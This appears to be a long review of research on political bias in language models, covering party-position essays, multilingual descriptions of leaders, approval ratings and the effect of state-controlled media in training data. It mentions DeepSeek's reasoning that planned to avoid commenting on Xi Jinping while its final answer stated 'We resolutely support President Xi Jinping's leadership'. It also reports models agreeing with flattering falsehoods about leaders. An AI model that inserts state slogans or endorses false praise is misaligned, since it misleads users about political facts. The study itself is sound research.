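| Christian Democrats | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.79–1.82 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.71–1.75 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for the number of comparisons. Bastiaan Bruinsma concludes in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that one cannot say the models support any party.

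The measure places models that write balanced texts closer to parties with moderate positions. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions. That distance would be 1 for a party that only mildly agreed or disagreed and 2 for one that always held the strongest view. GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, so its closeness to the Social Democrats and the Centre Party may partly reflect how moderately the websites coded those parties' answers.

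Prompt wording also matters. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites a text in favour. If other neutral prompts did the same, that would help explain why no model wrote mostly negative texts on any of the 107 issues. Most of Grok's texts were entirely supportive on 50 issues, and most of DeepSeek's on 38, but this does not mean that the models hold firm political opinions on that many issues.

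Grok differed from the other models more on particular issues than in its overall distance from the parties. It was much more supportive of making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.216 against an average of −0.034) and of deporting foreigners immediately for minor offences (+1.427 against +0.631). It opposed a third legal gender and strongly supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+1.922 against +0.789). Both answers are conservative, but one rejects a proposal and the other supports one, so a general tendency to agree with proposals cannot explain them.

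### Agreeing with a party and reacting to its name

The Swedish results are compatible with GPT-4o-mini's negative shift for right-wing parties, because the Swedish prompts never changed a proposal's sponsor. A model could write a balanced essay on deportation and still rate the same policy more harshly when it is attributed to the Sweden Democrats. Disagreement with a party's programme also does not imply a reaction to its name. A model could vote against most of a party's motions and still vote the same way whoever sponsored them, which would give an index of zero.

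The Swedish essays are better compared with the baseline votes, since both measure positions on issues. The votes leaned more clearly to the left, but they came from older models, which had to answer "for" or "against" in the Dutch and Norwegian tests. In the Swedish essays, the models could write a balanced text, and GPT usually did.

A model's distance from each party can also change with what users say about themselves. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compared six models' answers to American survey questions with those of Democrats and Republicans. The models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions, but on only 14–43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. The Swedish prompts contained no information about the user, so those results may not apply to someone with a long chat history.

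Party names still affect how some newer models report party positions. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash to report the positions of German and Dutch parties from passages in the prompt. In the German test, the models' average score for accuracy, impartiality and suitable caution was 97% when the passage was clear, 85% when it was vague and 80% when a second passage contradicted it. The failures varied with the party's label, which suggests that the models partly filled the gaps with what they associated with the party. This is evidence about how faithfully models report a party's views, not about whether they favour the party.

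Models can favor one party over others with the same policies. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models invented profiles of Japanese voters. When the voter held left-leaning views, all five tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties had identical positions on the relevant issues. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the information available about the parties, so a party that publishes more usable material could gain recommendations without matching the voter's views more closely.

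The sources a chatbot uses may also affect how it rates German parties. *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen* (Fratzscher, 2026) compared five chatbots' assessments of possible future German governments. SuperGrok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, rated the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) the most effective on almost half of the economic and social indicators, and relied mainly on the AfD's own sources. The other four chatbots gave very different assessments. Fratzscher suspects deliberate distortion, but a search system that ranked the party's pages too highly could produce the same result. Giving all five chatbots the same documents would show how much of the difference comes from the sources.

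## Descriptions and ratings of political leaders

Buyl and colleagues collected descriptions of political figures from 19 models in November and December 2024 and published their study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026.

### Describing 3,991 people in six languages

Buyl and colleagues took the names from Pantheon, a database of historical figures with Wikipedia pages. They looked for people born after 1850 and still alive in 1920 who had a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). They kept every activist, political scientist and diplomat who met these conditions. Politicians and soldiers also had to meet a minimum popularity threshold, and people in less political jobs had to meet a higher one. The final list of 3,991 people overrepresents Westerners, especially Americans, and underrepresents Africans.

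Each model described a person in one conversation and rated the sentiment of its own description in a separate one. In trials, models often refused to give a moral evaluation, but they refused less when asked what an unnamed "someone" thought. In the published example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described Edward Snowden's leaks, his life in Russia and the dispute over whether he is a hero or a traitor, then labelled the text neutral. GPT-4o compared each description with the person's Wikipedia summary to catch descriptions of the wrong person and invented life stories.

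The researchers converted the five labels into numbers from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive) and grouped people by 61 political tags adapted from the Manifesto Project, which classifies the content of parties' election programmes. They used GPT-4 to assign tags, such as support for human rights, based on each person's English Wikipedia summary. Snowden's tags include a positive view of Russia, probably because he took Russian citizenship, which is weak evidence of approval. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that tags based on English Wikipedia may also reflect Western opinion about who promoted peace or took part in corruption.

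All the results are relative. As an invented example, suppose supporters of China average 0.70 in Chinese and 0.62 across all languages, a difference of 0.08. If descriptions in Chinese are 0.03 more favourable to people in general, the researchers subtract that too, leaving +0.05. A positive result therefore means that supporters of China gain more from the switch to Chinese than other people do, but it does not mean that the models praise them.

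In English, French and Spanish, the models were relatively favourable to advocates of human rights, equality, minority groups and the environment. In Chinese, they favoured supporters of China and were much harsher on its critics. In Russian, they favoured supporters of Russia and critics of the West, and in Arabic they favoured advocates of free markets. Models developed in different regions differed in broadly the same ways as answers in those regions' main languages. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and were relatively unfavourable to advocates of human rights, equality and peace.

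The contrast was greatest when both the language and the developer's country changed. American models in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

### Creators' views or training text?

Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's ideology appears to reflect the worldview of its creators. Models describe the same person differently even in English, so differences between languages in the opinions found in training text cannot be the whole explanation. Among American models in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was relatively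 favourable to advocates for disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan to supporters of central planning.

Unlike those comparisons, the regional averages do not hold the language constant, because each model answered in the languages it supports. Half of the model–language pairs from Russian and Arab developers were in Russian or Arabic. The language averages, in turn, do not hold the developer constant. Chinese companies made four of the nine models that answered in Chinese but only one of the eleven that answered in French, so a difference between Chinese and French answers could come from the developers. Comparing the English answers of all 19 models, and the answers of the six models that support all six languages, would separate the effects of developer and language much better.

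Even a clear difference between developers would not show that models share their creators' opinions. A company that picks training text for its quality or price may end up with a slanted model even if nobody there holds those views. To test the claim, researchers would need a separate measure of the creators' beliefs. The study also found that the models of OpenAI and Anthropic were ideologically closer to Elon Musk's Grok than to Gemini, a grouping that the owners' politics would not obviously predict. Buyl and colleagues state that they did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

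Self-rating adds another uncertainty, because each score depends on how a model rates text as well as how it writes. Suppose an American and a Chinese model both write that a Hong Kong politician organised protests against the national security law. The American model may rate this as positive and the Chinese model as negative, so their scores would differ even though their users would see the same sentence. Self-rating can also hide a real difference if a model rates its own flattering description as neutral.

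Buyl and colleagues treat both the description a model writes and the rating it then gives that description as expressions of the model's ideology. That makes sense for comparing models' values, but a user who asks about a politician never sees the rating. If every model rated every other model's descriptions, the results would show how much of the gap between models comes from the descriptions themselves.

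### Public figures on the left and right

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) was published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Rozado had models write about 290 public figures, including American presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, as well as leaders of other Western countries. GPT-4o-mini then labelled every text's sentiment toward the person as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). A senator with 30 positive, 60 neutral and 10 negative texts would average +0.20.

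Instruction-tuned models wrote more favourably about people left of centre than right of centre, and their sentiment toward the right also varied more. Base models leaned the same way, but much less. As a check, Rozado included LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, two experimental models further trained on politically slanted text, and each wrote more favourably about its own side. The measure can therefore detect a strong slant, but this check does not separate a slant from real differences between the politicians' records. A comparison of equally prominent senators without major scandals would be a stricter test.

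Part of Rozado's gap may come from how the judge, GPT-4o-mini, responds to names. The model was harsher on right-wing names in both the 2025 name-swapping audit and the parliamentary voting test. Replacing each name with a placeholder before the rating would have reduced this risk.

Rozado also measured the models' language without a model judge, using 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use more than Republicans do, and 1,000 that Republicans use more. When writing about public figures and policies, all the instruction-tuned models used language closer to the Democrats'. The method seems sound for news. In a million articles from 48 outlets, use of the phrases correlated at 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' political bias from AllSides, a media-rating organisation. But Rozado acknowledges that Democratic phrases such as "gun violence" may simply be more common in everyday English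 than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". A model could also use a party's vocabulary without praising its politicians.

Rozado combined the sentiment and vocabulary measures with policy recommendations and political questionnaires to rank 20 models by bias. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the most biased and Grok was the second least biased. Buyl and colleagues also found a contrast between Gemini and Grok. But they found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models similar to Grok, while Rozado ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet sixth least biased and GPT-4o seventeenth.

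A conservative think tank has an interest in finding that chatbots lean left. The direction of the result is still credible because the name-swapping audits, which control for differences between politicians' records, found a similar lean, but the size of the gap is less certain.

### Approval of democratic and authoritarian leaders

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked models for their verdicts directly. Their measure, FavScore, averages the answers to the 39 poll questions. Seventeen are about a leader's traits and ten about policies. There are four each on overall approval, the emotions that the leader evokes and the country's prospects. Eight models answered in English and Mandarin about the leaders in office in April 2025, and had to choose "strongly disapprove", "disapprove", "approve" or "strongly approve". With the answers numbered from 1 to 4, the formula

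s = (x − 2.5) / 1.5

turns each answer x into −1, −0.33, +0.33 or +1. The researchers divided the leaders into democratic and authoritarian ones with data from V-Dem, an institute that classifies political systems. The table gives the average scores, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Model | English: authoritarian | English: democratic | Gap | Mandarin: authoritarian | Mandarin: democratic | Gap |
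|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | +0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.09 | +0.05 | 0.15 | +0.09 | +0.20 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.06 | +0.21 | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.22 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.14 | +0.05 | +0.21 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta | −0.05 | +0.19 | 0.24 | −0.01 | +0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | +0.20 | 0.18 | +0.15 | +0.20 | 0.05 |
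| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 | +0.11 | 0.19 | +0.08 | +0.20 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 | +0.28 | +0.31 | 0.04 |

All eight models rated democratic leaders more favourably in both languages. The average gap was 0.17 in English, equivalent to answering about ten of the 39 questions one step more favourably for a democratic leader, and 0.11 in Mandarin. The gap in either language could reflect what the leaders have done. The change between languages is better evidence that something other than the leaders' records affects the ratings, because those records are the same in both languages.

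Much of that change came from higher ratings for both groups in Mandarin, where authoritarian leaders gained 0.17 on average and democratic leaders gained 0.10. Ministral-8B, the smallest model, rated both groups below zero in English but gave them the two highest scores in the table in Mandarin. A Mandarin translation of "approve" that sounds milder than the English word could raise everyone's ratings, though it would not obviously raise those of authoritarian leaders more. The researchers suggest that state-aligned Chinese text may also contribute.

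The change was tested with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two sets of scores are, counting differences in spread as well as in average. The distance between democratic and authoritarian leaders changed significantly in six models. It shrank in five of them and grew slightly in Grok, so only five models support the conclusion that Mandarin narrows the difference.

Some authoritarian leaders received very high ratings. Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Mohammed bin Zayed Al Nahyan of the United Arab Emirates were each among the five highest-rated leaders in nine of the 16 combinations of model and language. The questions may explain this, since several are about competence, such as whether a leader has a clear plan or is willing to make hard decisions. A model could answer yes about an effective autocrat without endorsing autocracy. The two categories are also broad. V-Dem classified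 Ukraine as an electoral autocracy, so Volodymyr Zelenskyy's high ratings slightly raised the authoritarian average.

#### Answers without a neutral option

FavScore makes models easy to compare, but its scale has no midpoint, so even a model with a balanced assessment has to approve or disapprove. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify samples of the explanations that came with valid answers. Llama 4 Maverick hedged in 26% of its explanations in English and 49% in Mandarin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hedged or declined to judge in 27% in English and 67% in Mandarin. All these answers still count as approval or disapproval, so part of each model's shift between languages may come from which option it picks when there is no neutral one.

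The researchers tested a neutral option on the F-scale, a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes, and it made no significant difference for three models. But statements about obedience and honour may prompt less caution than questions about a named head of state.

Missing answers can also distort the averages. Grok gave no valid answer to 68.5% of the questions in Mandarin, and Claude gave none to about a third in each language. The researchers consider this unlikely to bias the comparison, because the failures were split almost evenly between democratic and authoritarian leaders. The scores of individual leaders could still be distorted. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was among Claude's five highest-rated leaders in English, but his score was based on only 16 answers. If a model skips the questions on which it would have criticised a leader, that leader's average will be too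 high.

### Authoritarian role models

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked the models, without mentioning politics, to name role models for 222 nationalities. In English, 38% of the names belonged to political figures, and a model judge classified 36% of those figures as authoritarian, or about 14% of all names. In Mandarin, 45% of the names belonged to political figures, and the judge classified 42% of them as authoritarian, or about 19% of all names. The lists included Fidel Castro, Bashar al-Assad and Nicaragua's president, Daniel Ortega.

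One possible reason is that "role model" can mean an important person as well as an admirable one. In a smaller test with 20 countries and three models, the researchers added a definition that stressed positive qualities. The share of authoritarian figures among the political figures DeepSeek named fell from 33% to 19% in English and from 63% to 35% in Mandarin. Llama's share in Mandarin rose slightly, from 64% to 67%. In every case, the share was higher when the prompt asked for famous people than when it asked for role models, so the models distinguish between the two.

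The definition of "authoritarian" also inflates the figures. The judge had to label members of a government authoritarian if the regime lacked free multiparty elections or severely violated any of five conditions, one of which is that most adults can vote. On a strict reading, this would cover the first presidents of the United States. For countries under authoritarian rule, 67% of the political role models that LLMs named were authoritarian, but some of those countries have had few democratic leaders to name. The test shows how often LLMs name the rulers of undemocratic states as role models, which could mislead a student, but it is weak evidence that LLMs approve of authoritarian rule.

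### Do models favour their own country's leaders?

The FavScore results contain some evidence of home bias. Both Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, rated Chinese leader Xi Jinping among their top five leaders in both languages. Claude was the only other model to rate him that highly, in Mandarin, and it answered just 17 of the 39 questions about him.

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, tested for home bias in March 2025. They had DeepSeek, Grok, a model from France's Mistral and one from OpenAI rate six leaders and ten countries, territories and international organisations. They call the OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini in one passage and GPT-4o in others. The scale ran from 1 (very unfavourable) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (very favourable). Each prompt required 72 ratings and allowed no explanation.

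In English, all four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Zelenskyy above neutral, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump below it. Only DeepSeek rated Xi above neutral. The table shows how much higher or lower DeepSeek's general rating of each leader was than the other models' ratings.

| Leader | Compared with Mistral | Compared with OpenAI's model | Compared with Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | +1.06 | +1.38 | +1.64 |
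| Vladimir Putin | +0.70 | +0.46 | +1.17 |
| Emmanuel Macron | +0.76 | +0.35 | +0.99 |
| Donald Trump | +0.60 | +0.57 | +0.78 |
| Volodymyr Zelenskyy | 0.00 | +0.11 | −0.01 |
| Joe Biden | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.21 |

On a five-point scale, DeepSeek rated Xi 1.36 points higher than the other three models did on average. It also gave Putin, Macron and Trump higher ratings than the other models did. Across the five foreign leaders, its ratings were 0.43 points higher, which leaves a large difference of roughly 0.9 points specific to Xi. DeepSeek still rated Macron above Xi, and it rated Xi's human rights record slightly below neutral.

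The favouritism barely extended to China itself. DeepSeek's rating of the country was only 0.04 points above that of OpenAI's model and 0.15 above Mistral's, though it was 0.72 above Grok's. The Western models showed no clear home bias. Mistral rated Macron lower than DeepSeek and OpenAI's model did, and OpenAI's model rated the United States slightly lower than DeepSeek did. Grok was very favourable to Zelenskyy, whom Musk was publicly criticising at the time. This is some evidence against the claim that models reflect their creators' views, although DeepSeek's result for Xi supports that claim.

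Of the two models tested, DeepSeek rated Xi higher when the prompt was switched to Chinese, and OpenAI's model rated him lower. DeepSeek's rating of Xi rose by 1.51 points in the simplified characters of mainland China and by 0.99 in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong, while its rating of Biden fell by 0.99 in both. OpenAI's model rated Xi 0.18 points lower in simplified characters and 0.31 lower in traditional ones. Chang and colleagues write that ratings of China also rose in Chinese, but their tables show no change for DeepSeek and a rise of at most 0.05 for OpenAI's model.

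The samples are large, ranging from 1,200 repetitions of the questionnaire for DeepSeek to 10,000 for Mistral. Repeating a question shows only how stable the answer is, not how it would change if the question were worded differently. So many repetitions also make differences as small as 0.04 points statistically significant. The ratings were stable. Varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, moved DeepSeek's average ratings by no more than 0.6 points.

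#### Looking for the cause in the model's reasoning

Chang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek to justify its ratings and examined the text it produced before the final answer. That text described the request as a "highly sensitive topic" and included a plan to avoid commenting on Xi's domestic policies, but the final answer included the sentence "We resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership". Chang and colleagues consider this direct evidence of a guardrail, a rule that restricts a model's output.

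The reasoning is good evidence that DeepSeek treats Xi as a special case and that its rating is not simply an assessment of his record, but it does not show where the caution came from. DeepSeek's developers could have trained it to avoid the subject, or it could have learned both the caution and the slogan from official Chinese text. Chang and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to give auditors access to such reasoning. They did not test any way to reduce the favouritism.

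### Favourability and false claims

A rating matters more if it affects what a model presents as true, so *Do language models favor their home countries?* includes an experiment on false claims with DeepSeek and OpenAI's model. The prompt assigned the model an attitude, for example by telling it that it was very favourable toward Putin. The model then rated from 1 to 5 how much it agreed with flattering and damaging statements. The flattering statements included claims that Putin rides bears and that Zelenskyy personally leads combat missions. The damaging ones included claims that Trump faked COVID-19 and that Xi was under house arrest during a coup. The researchers ran 500 trials for each of the five attitudes.

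Both models agreed more with flattering falsehoods about a leader when the prompt assigned a more favourable attitude. They agreed less with damaging falsehoods, but this pattern was less consistent. The assigned attitude had much less influence on whether OpenAI's model accepted the damaging falsehoods, and DeepSeek rejected those about Xi and Macron regardless of the attitude. Chang and colleagues conclude that guardrails against offensive content block attacks on leaders better than they block false praise, so propaganda that glorifies a leader may pass more easily. This is plausible, but most of these results depend on one statement per leader. The damaging falsehood about Macron, for instance, was that his wife is transgender, and a model might reject that because of its training on gender, whatever its attitude to Macron.

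The larger problem is that the researchers assigned the attitudes. If a model is told to admire Putin and then agrees with praise of him, it may simply be playing the role. Some of the statements also mix fact with opinion. One calls Zelenskyy the "hero of our time" and says he leads combat missions, and a model playing an admirer could agree with the first part without accepting the second.

The experiment therefore does not establish that DeepSeek's own preference for Xi makes it accept false claims about him. One comparison even suggests otherwise, because DeepSeek rated Xi 0.98 points higher than OpenAI's model did, but OpenAI's model agreed slightly more (by 0.16 points) with the statement about Xi that the researchers used to compare the two. A better test would assign no attitude and give both models many false claims about each leader, all equally flattering and free of opinion. If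 DeepSeek accepted more of the claims about Xi than OpenAI's model did, but no more of those about Zelenskyy, whom both models rate about equally, its preference for Xi would be the likely reason.

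## Prompt language and state-controlled media

Models rated authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin than in English. One possible reason is that Chinese training text contains more of what the Chinese government wants people to read. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in six studies, reported in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They argue that governments that control the press already influence chatbots built in other countries, because AI companies train models on the open web, where official text is free and plentiful.

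For this to be true, official text has to be in the training data, training on it has to make models more favourable, and the change has to persist in the products people use. The first two studies examine the training data, the third is an experiment on a small model, and the other three compare commercial models' answers in different languages.

The researchers studied state-coordinated media, news that a government has scripted or selected for publication. Their first collection has 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to scripts from the central government. The articles ran in ordinary newspapers, so readers would not know they were scripted. The second collection has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

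### Official wording in Chinese web text

In the first study, the researchers searched for this material in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models, which has about 189 million pages in Chinese. They counted the five-word sequences that a page had in common with a state-coordinated article. If no sequence repeats within either text, the measure is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in page × sequences in article)

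A page counted as a match if it scored at least 0.2. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 86% involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64%. The rate was roughly the same for pages about football or the weather, but between 3.28% and 23.98% for pages with keywords about political leaders and institutions. When a model is trained on Chinese web pages, the text about Chinese politics will therefore often contain official wording.

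A page can count as a match even if only part of it is official text. If a page with 1,600 sequences includes an entire article of 100, the similarity is 100 / √(1,600 × 100), or 0.25, so the page counts even though 15/16 of it is other text. The research assistants found that many matched pages mixed unrelated content. The share of official text in the collection could therefore be well below 1.64%. On the other hand, the two collections contain only part of what the state publishes, and the match rate was higher for articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of the main television news.

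Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of the official wording. Counting pages by web address can also miss much of this wording. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that pages from state media outlets made up only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, another open training collection.

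*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary for general readers in Good Authority, reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common in a typical training set as Chinese Wikipedia. That figure compares pages containing passages that match official text with pages at a Wikipedia address, so it leaves out copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for official text, the ratio was about 12.

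### Completing official phrases from memory

OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data, so in the second study the researchers tested whether the companies' models could recite official text. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages, and 1,000 typical of the other pages. They gave a model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. The phrase counted as memorised if the two differed by less than 40% of their characters, so a model could get up to seven characters wrong in a 20-character ending.

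Three GPT models and two Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general phrases. Some of the official phrases were strings of slogans, such as a call to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences". The rates fell by about half with a stricter limit of 20%.

To check whether the official phrases were easy to guess, the researchers searched 9.5 million web pages for the endings that followed each opening. They found only one ending for 44% of the general phrases but for 6% of the official ones, so the official phrases were harder to guess.

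This is good evidence that the models saw the wording repeatedly in training. The models could also reproduce some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from heavily reprinted articles, which suggests that the articles themselves were in the data. Slogans alone are weaker evidence of this, because they spread far beyond the articles that first used them. Neither result shows an effect on the models' opinions, because a model can complete a slogan without becoming more favourable to the party that wrote it.

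### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested for that effect by changing a model's training data. The researchers started with a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese, and trained three copies on up to 64,000 more Chinese documents each. The first copy received scripted news. The second received unscripted articles from the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The third received general web pages from CulturaX, excluding those that resembled state-coordinated media.

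The researchers then trained every copy to follow instructions, mostly in English, and asked each one 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer of a Llama 2 model that had received only the instruction training. If the extra documents had no effect, a copy would win about half the comparisons. The copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles won almost 80% of them when the questions were in Chinese.

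Both control copies also became more favourable, though less so. The change in the copy trained on general web pages suggests that some of the effect comes from training on any Chinese text. The smaller change in the copy trained on unscripted articles suggests that news from state-controlled papers has its full effect only when the government has scripted it. However, the topic categories were broad, so the scripted articles may have contained more about national leaders than the unscripted ones did. Censors also remove criticism from ordinary sites, so the web pages reflect state influence that a search for official wording cannot detect.

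The answers changed in substance as well as tone. Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages said it was. The copy trained on scripted news denied it and called China a democracy, while the copy trained on unscripted news called the political system a hybrid. The copy trained on web pages was not always more critical of China than the one trained on unscripted news. Asked whether local elections were fair, it said yes and wrongly described China as having a multi-party system, whereas the copy trained on unscripted news listed several unfair rules.

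Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the language of the articles, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. These languages share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese, so the model's associations seem to depend partly on the written characters. English answers also became somewhat more favourable to China. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the training probably did not just make the model more positive about everything.

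This experiment is the strongest evidence that official text can cause a favourable slant, but it cannot show how large the effect is in a commercial model. Llama 2's training data contained little other Chinese text to dilute the articles, and the articles were added late in training, when new text tends to have more influence. The effect was also smaller when the later instruction training was in Chinese. It recurred in a newer model, Llama 3.1.

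### Commercial models in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. For the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions in both Chinese and English, such as whether Xi is an autocrat and whether China's legislature is a "rubber stamp". They translated each pair of answers into one language so that nine research assistants could compare them without being told which answer came from which prompt. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time for 191 questions about other subjects.

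Given the second figure, a general effect of translation is unlikely to explain the result, because it would also have affected the other subjects. Translation could still have changed terms specific to Chinese politics. The 52.8% is also an average, and the Chinese-prompted answer clearly won on some of the other questions and clearly lost on others.

The researchers repeated the comparison with model judges and 828 questions about six countries. Answers about China were more favourable when the prompt was in Chinese in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Some models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Opus judged the Claude models, so a judge sometimes scored its own answers. The risk of bias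 from this is smaller than in other audits, because both answers in a pair came from the same model. Correcting the estimates with human labels barely changed them.

These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much. They do not show whether the English answer was too harsh, the Chinese one too kind, or both. They also do not isolate the state's role, since Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China for other reasons, such as national pride, and a company may train its model differently in each language.

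The choice of model can matter more than the choice of language. When the researchers compared answers in the same language, DeepSeek R1's were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions. As with DeepSeek's high ratings of Xi, the cause could be official text in DeepSeek's training data or choices made by its developers.

#### Questions from real users

The fifth study used questions from the public, because people might rarely ask a chatbot whether Xi is a dictator. It took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All the commercial models tested were again more favourable in Chinese, as judged by GPT-4o.

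From a hand-checked sample, the researchers estimated that about 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese-language conversations began with a prompt about Chinese politics. Of the 98 such prompts in the sample, 46 asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 asked for information or an opinion. The slant may therefore reach many readers through text that someone else asked a chatbot to write. These shares may not represent Chinese speakers in general, because WildChat's users volunteered their conversations in return for free access and some contributed many.

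### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. If state control of the media causes it, models should favour a government more in its country's language than in English, and the difference should be larger where the press is less free. The researchers chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that other countries' media would have less influence on the training text. They asked four GPT and Claude models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

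The less free a country's press, the more often models answered more favourably in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, answers in the two languages were similar or the English ones were slightly more favourable. The relationship was weaker for questions about leaders, especially in the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging individual politicians.

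This is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. The group with the least press freedom is India, Vietnam, Türkiye, Tajikistan, Pakistan and Turkmenistan, while the six countries with the most are all Nordic or Baltic. Those six are richer, and a model may also handle Norwegian better than Tajik. The index also covers more than state control of content, including the safety of journalists and economic pressure on the press.

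The researchers ruled out some alternative explanations. Five other measures of censorship and media freedom gave similar results, although the correlation was weaker for a government's technical capacity to censor. The pattern also held with Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, and with Chinese for every model except Claude Sonnet. Most importantly, the relationship did not generally appear when the models were asked about the United States or China in the same languages. A model that was more positive in Tajik about everything would have favoured those countries too. But this check does not rule out patriotic writing by ordinary people as the cause, because that would also favour only their own country.

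A more direct test would replace press freedom with the share of each language's training text that comes from the government in question. Li and colleagues provide some of the data for FineWeb-2, where state media supply 8.3% of the Turkmen pages, against 1.0% of the Russian ones, because there is so little other Turkmen text. However, these shares include foreign state media, so a high share does not necessarily favour the local government. For example, state media make up 17.8% of Uyghur pages, but the American government's Radio Free Asia also publishes in Uyghur.

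#### Vaccine schedules as a comparison

Waight and colleagues also tested the effect of prompt language on questions with checkable answers. They asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses. The models usually gave the American schedule. Even when a country's own advice differed, they gave the American recommendation between 51% and 69% of the time. But for these countries, the models were more likely to give the local schedule if most of the language's speakers lived in the country.

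This evidence does not depend on anyone's judgement of tone, and it supports the idea that an institution can influence answers in a language where it supplies much of the text. It also shows that the mechanism is not specific to propaganda. A health ministry can have the same kind of influence as a publicity department, and a parent may want the ministry to have it.

### Repeating the studies on 2026 models

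All the commercial models in the *Nature* paper were old by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer ones. The companion website's *Model Audit* lists nine models for the comparison of Chinese and English: GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, and Grok 4 and 4.3. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when prompted in Chinese than in English. A panel of six model judges replaced the single judge, which reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences.

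Good Authority shows that the relationship with press freedom also held for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries, the original 37 plus China. The website's *Cross-National Audit* reports the same pattern for the newer models, although a single judge scored DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3.

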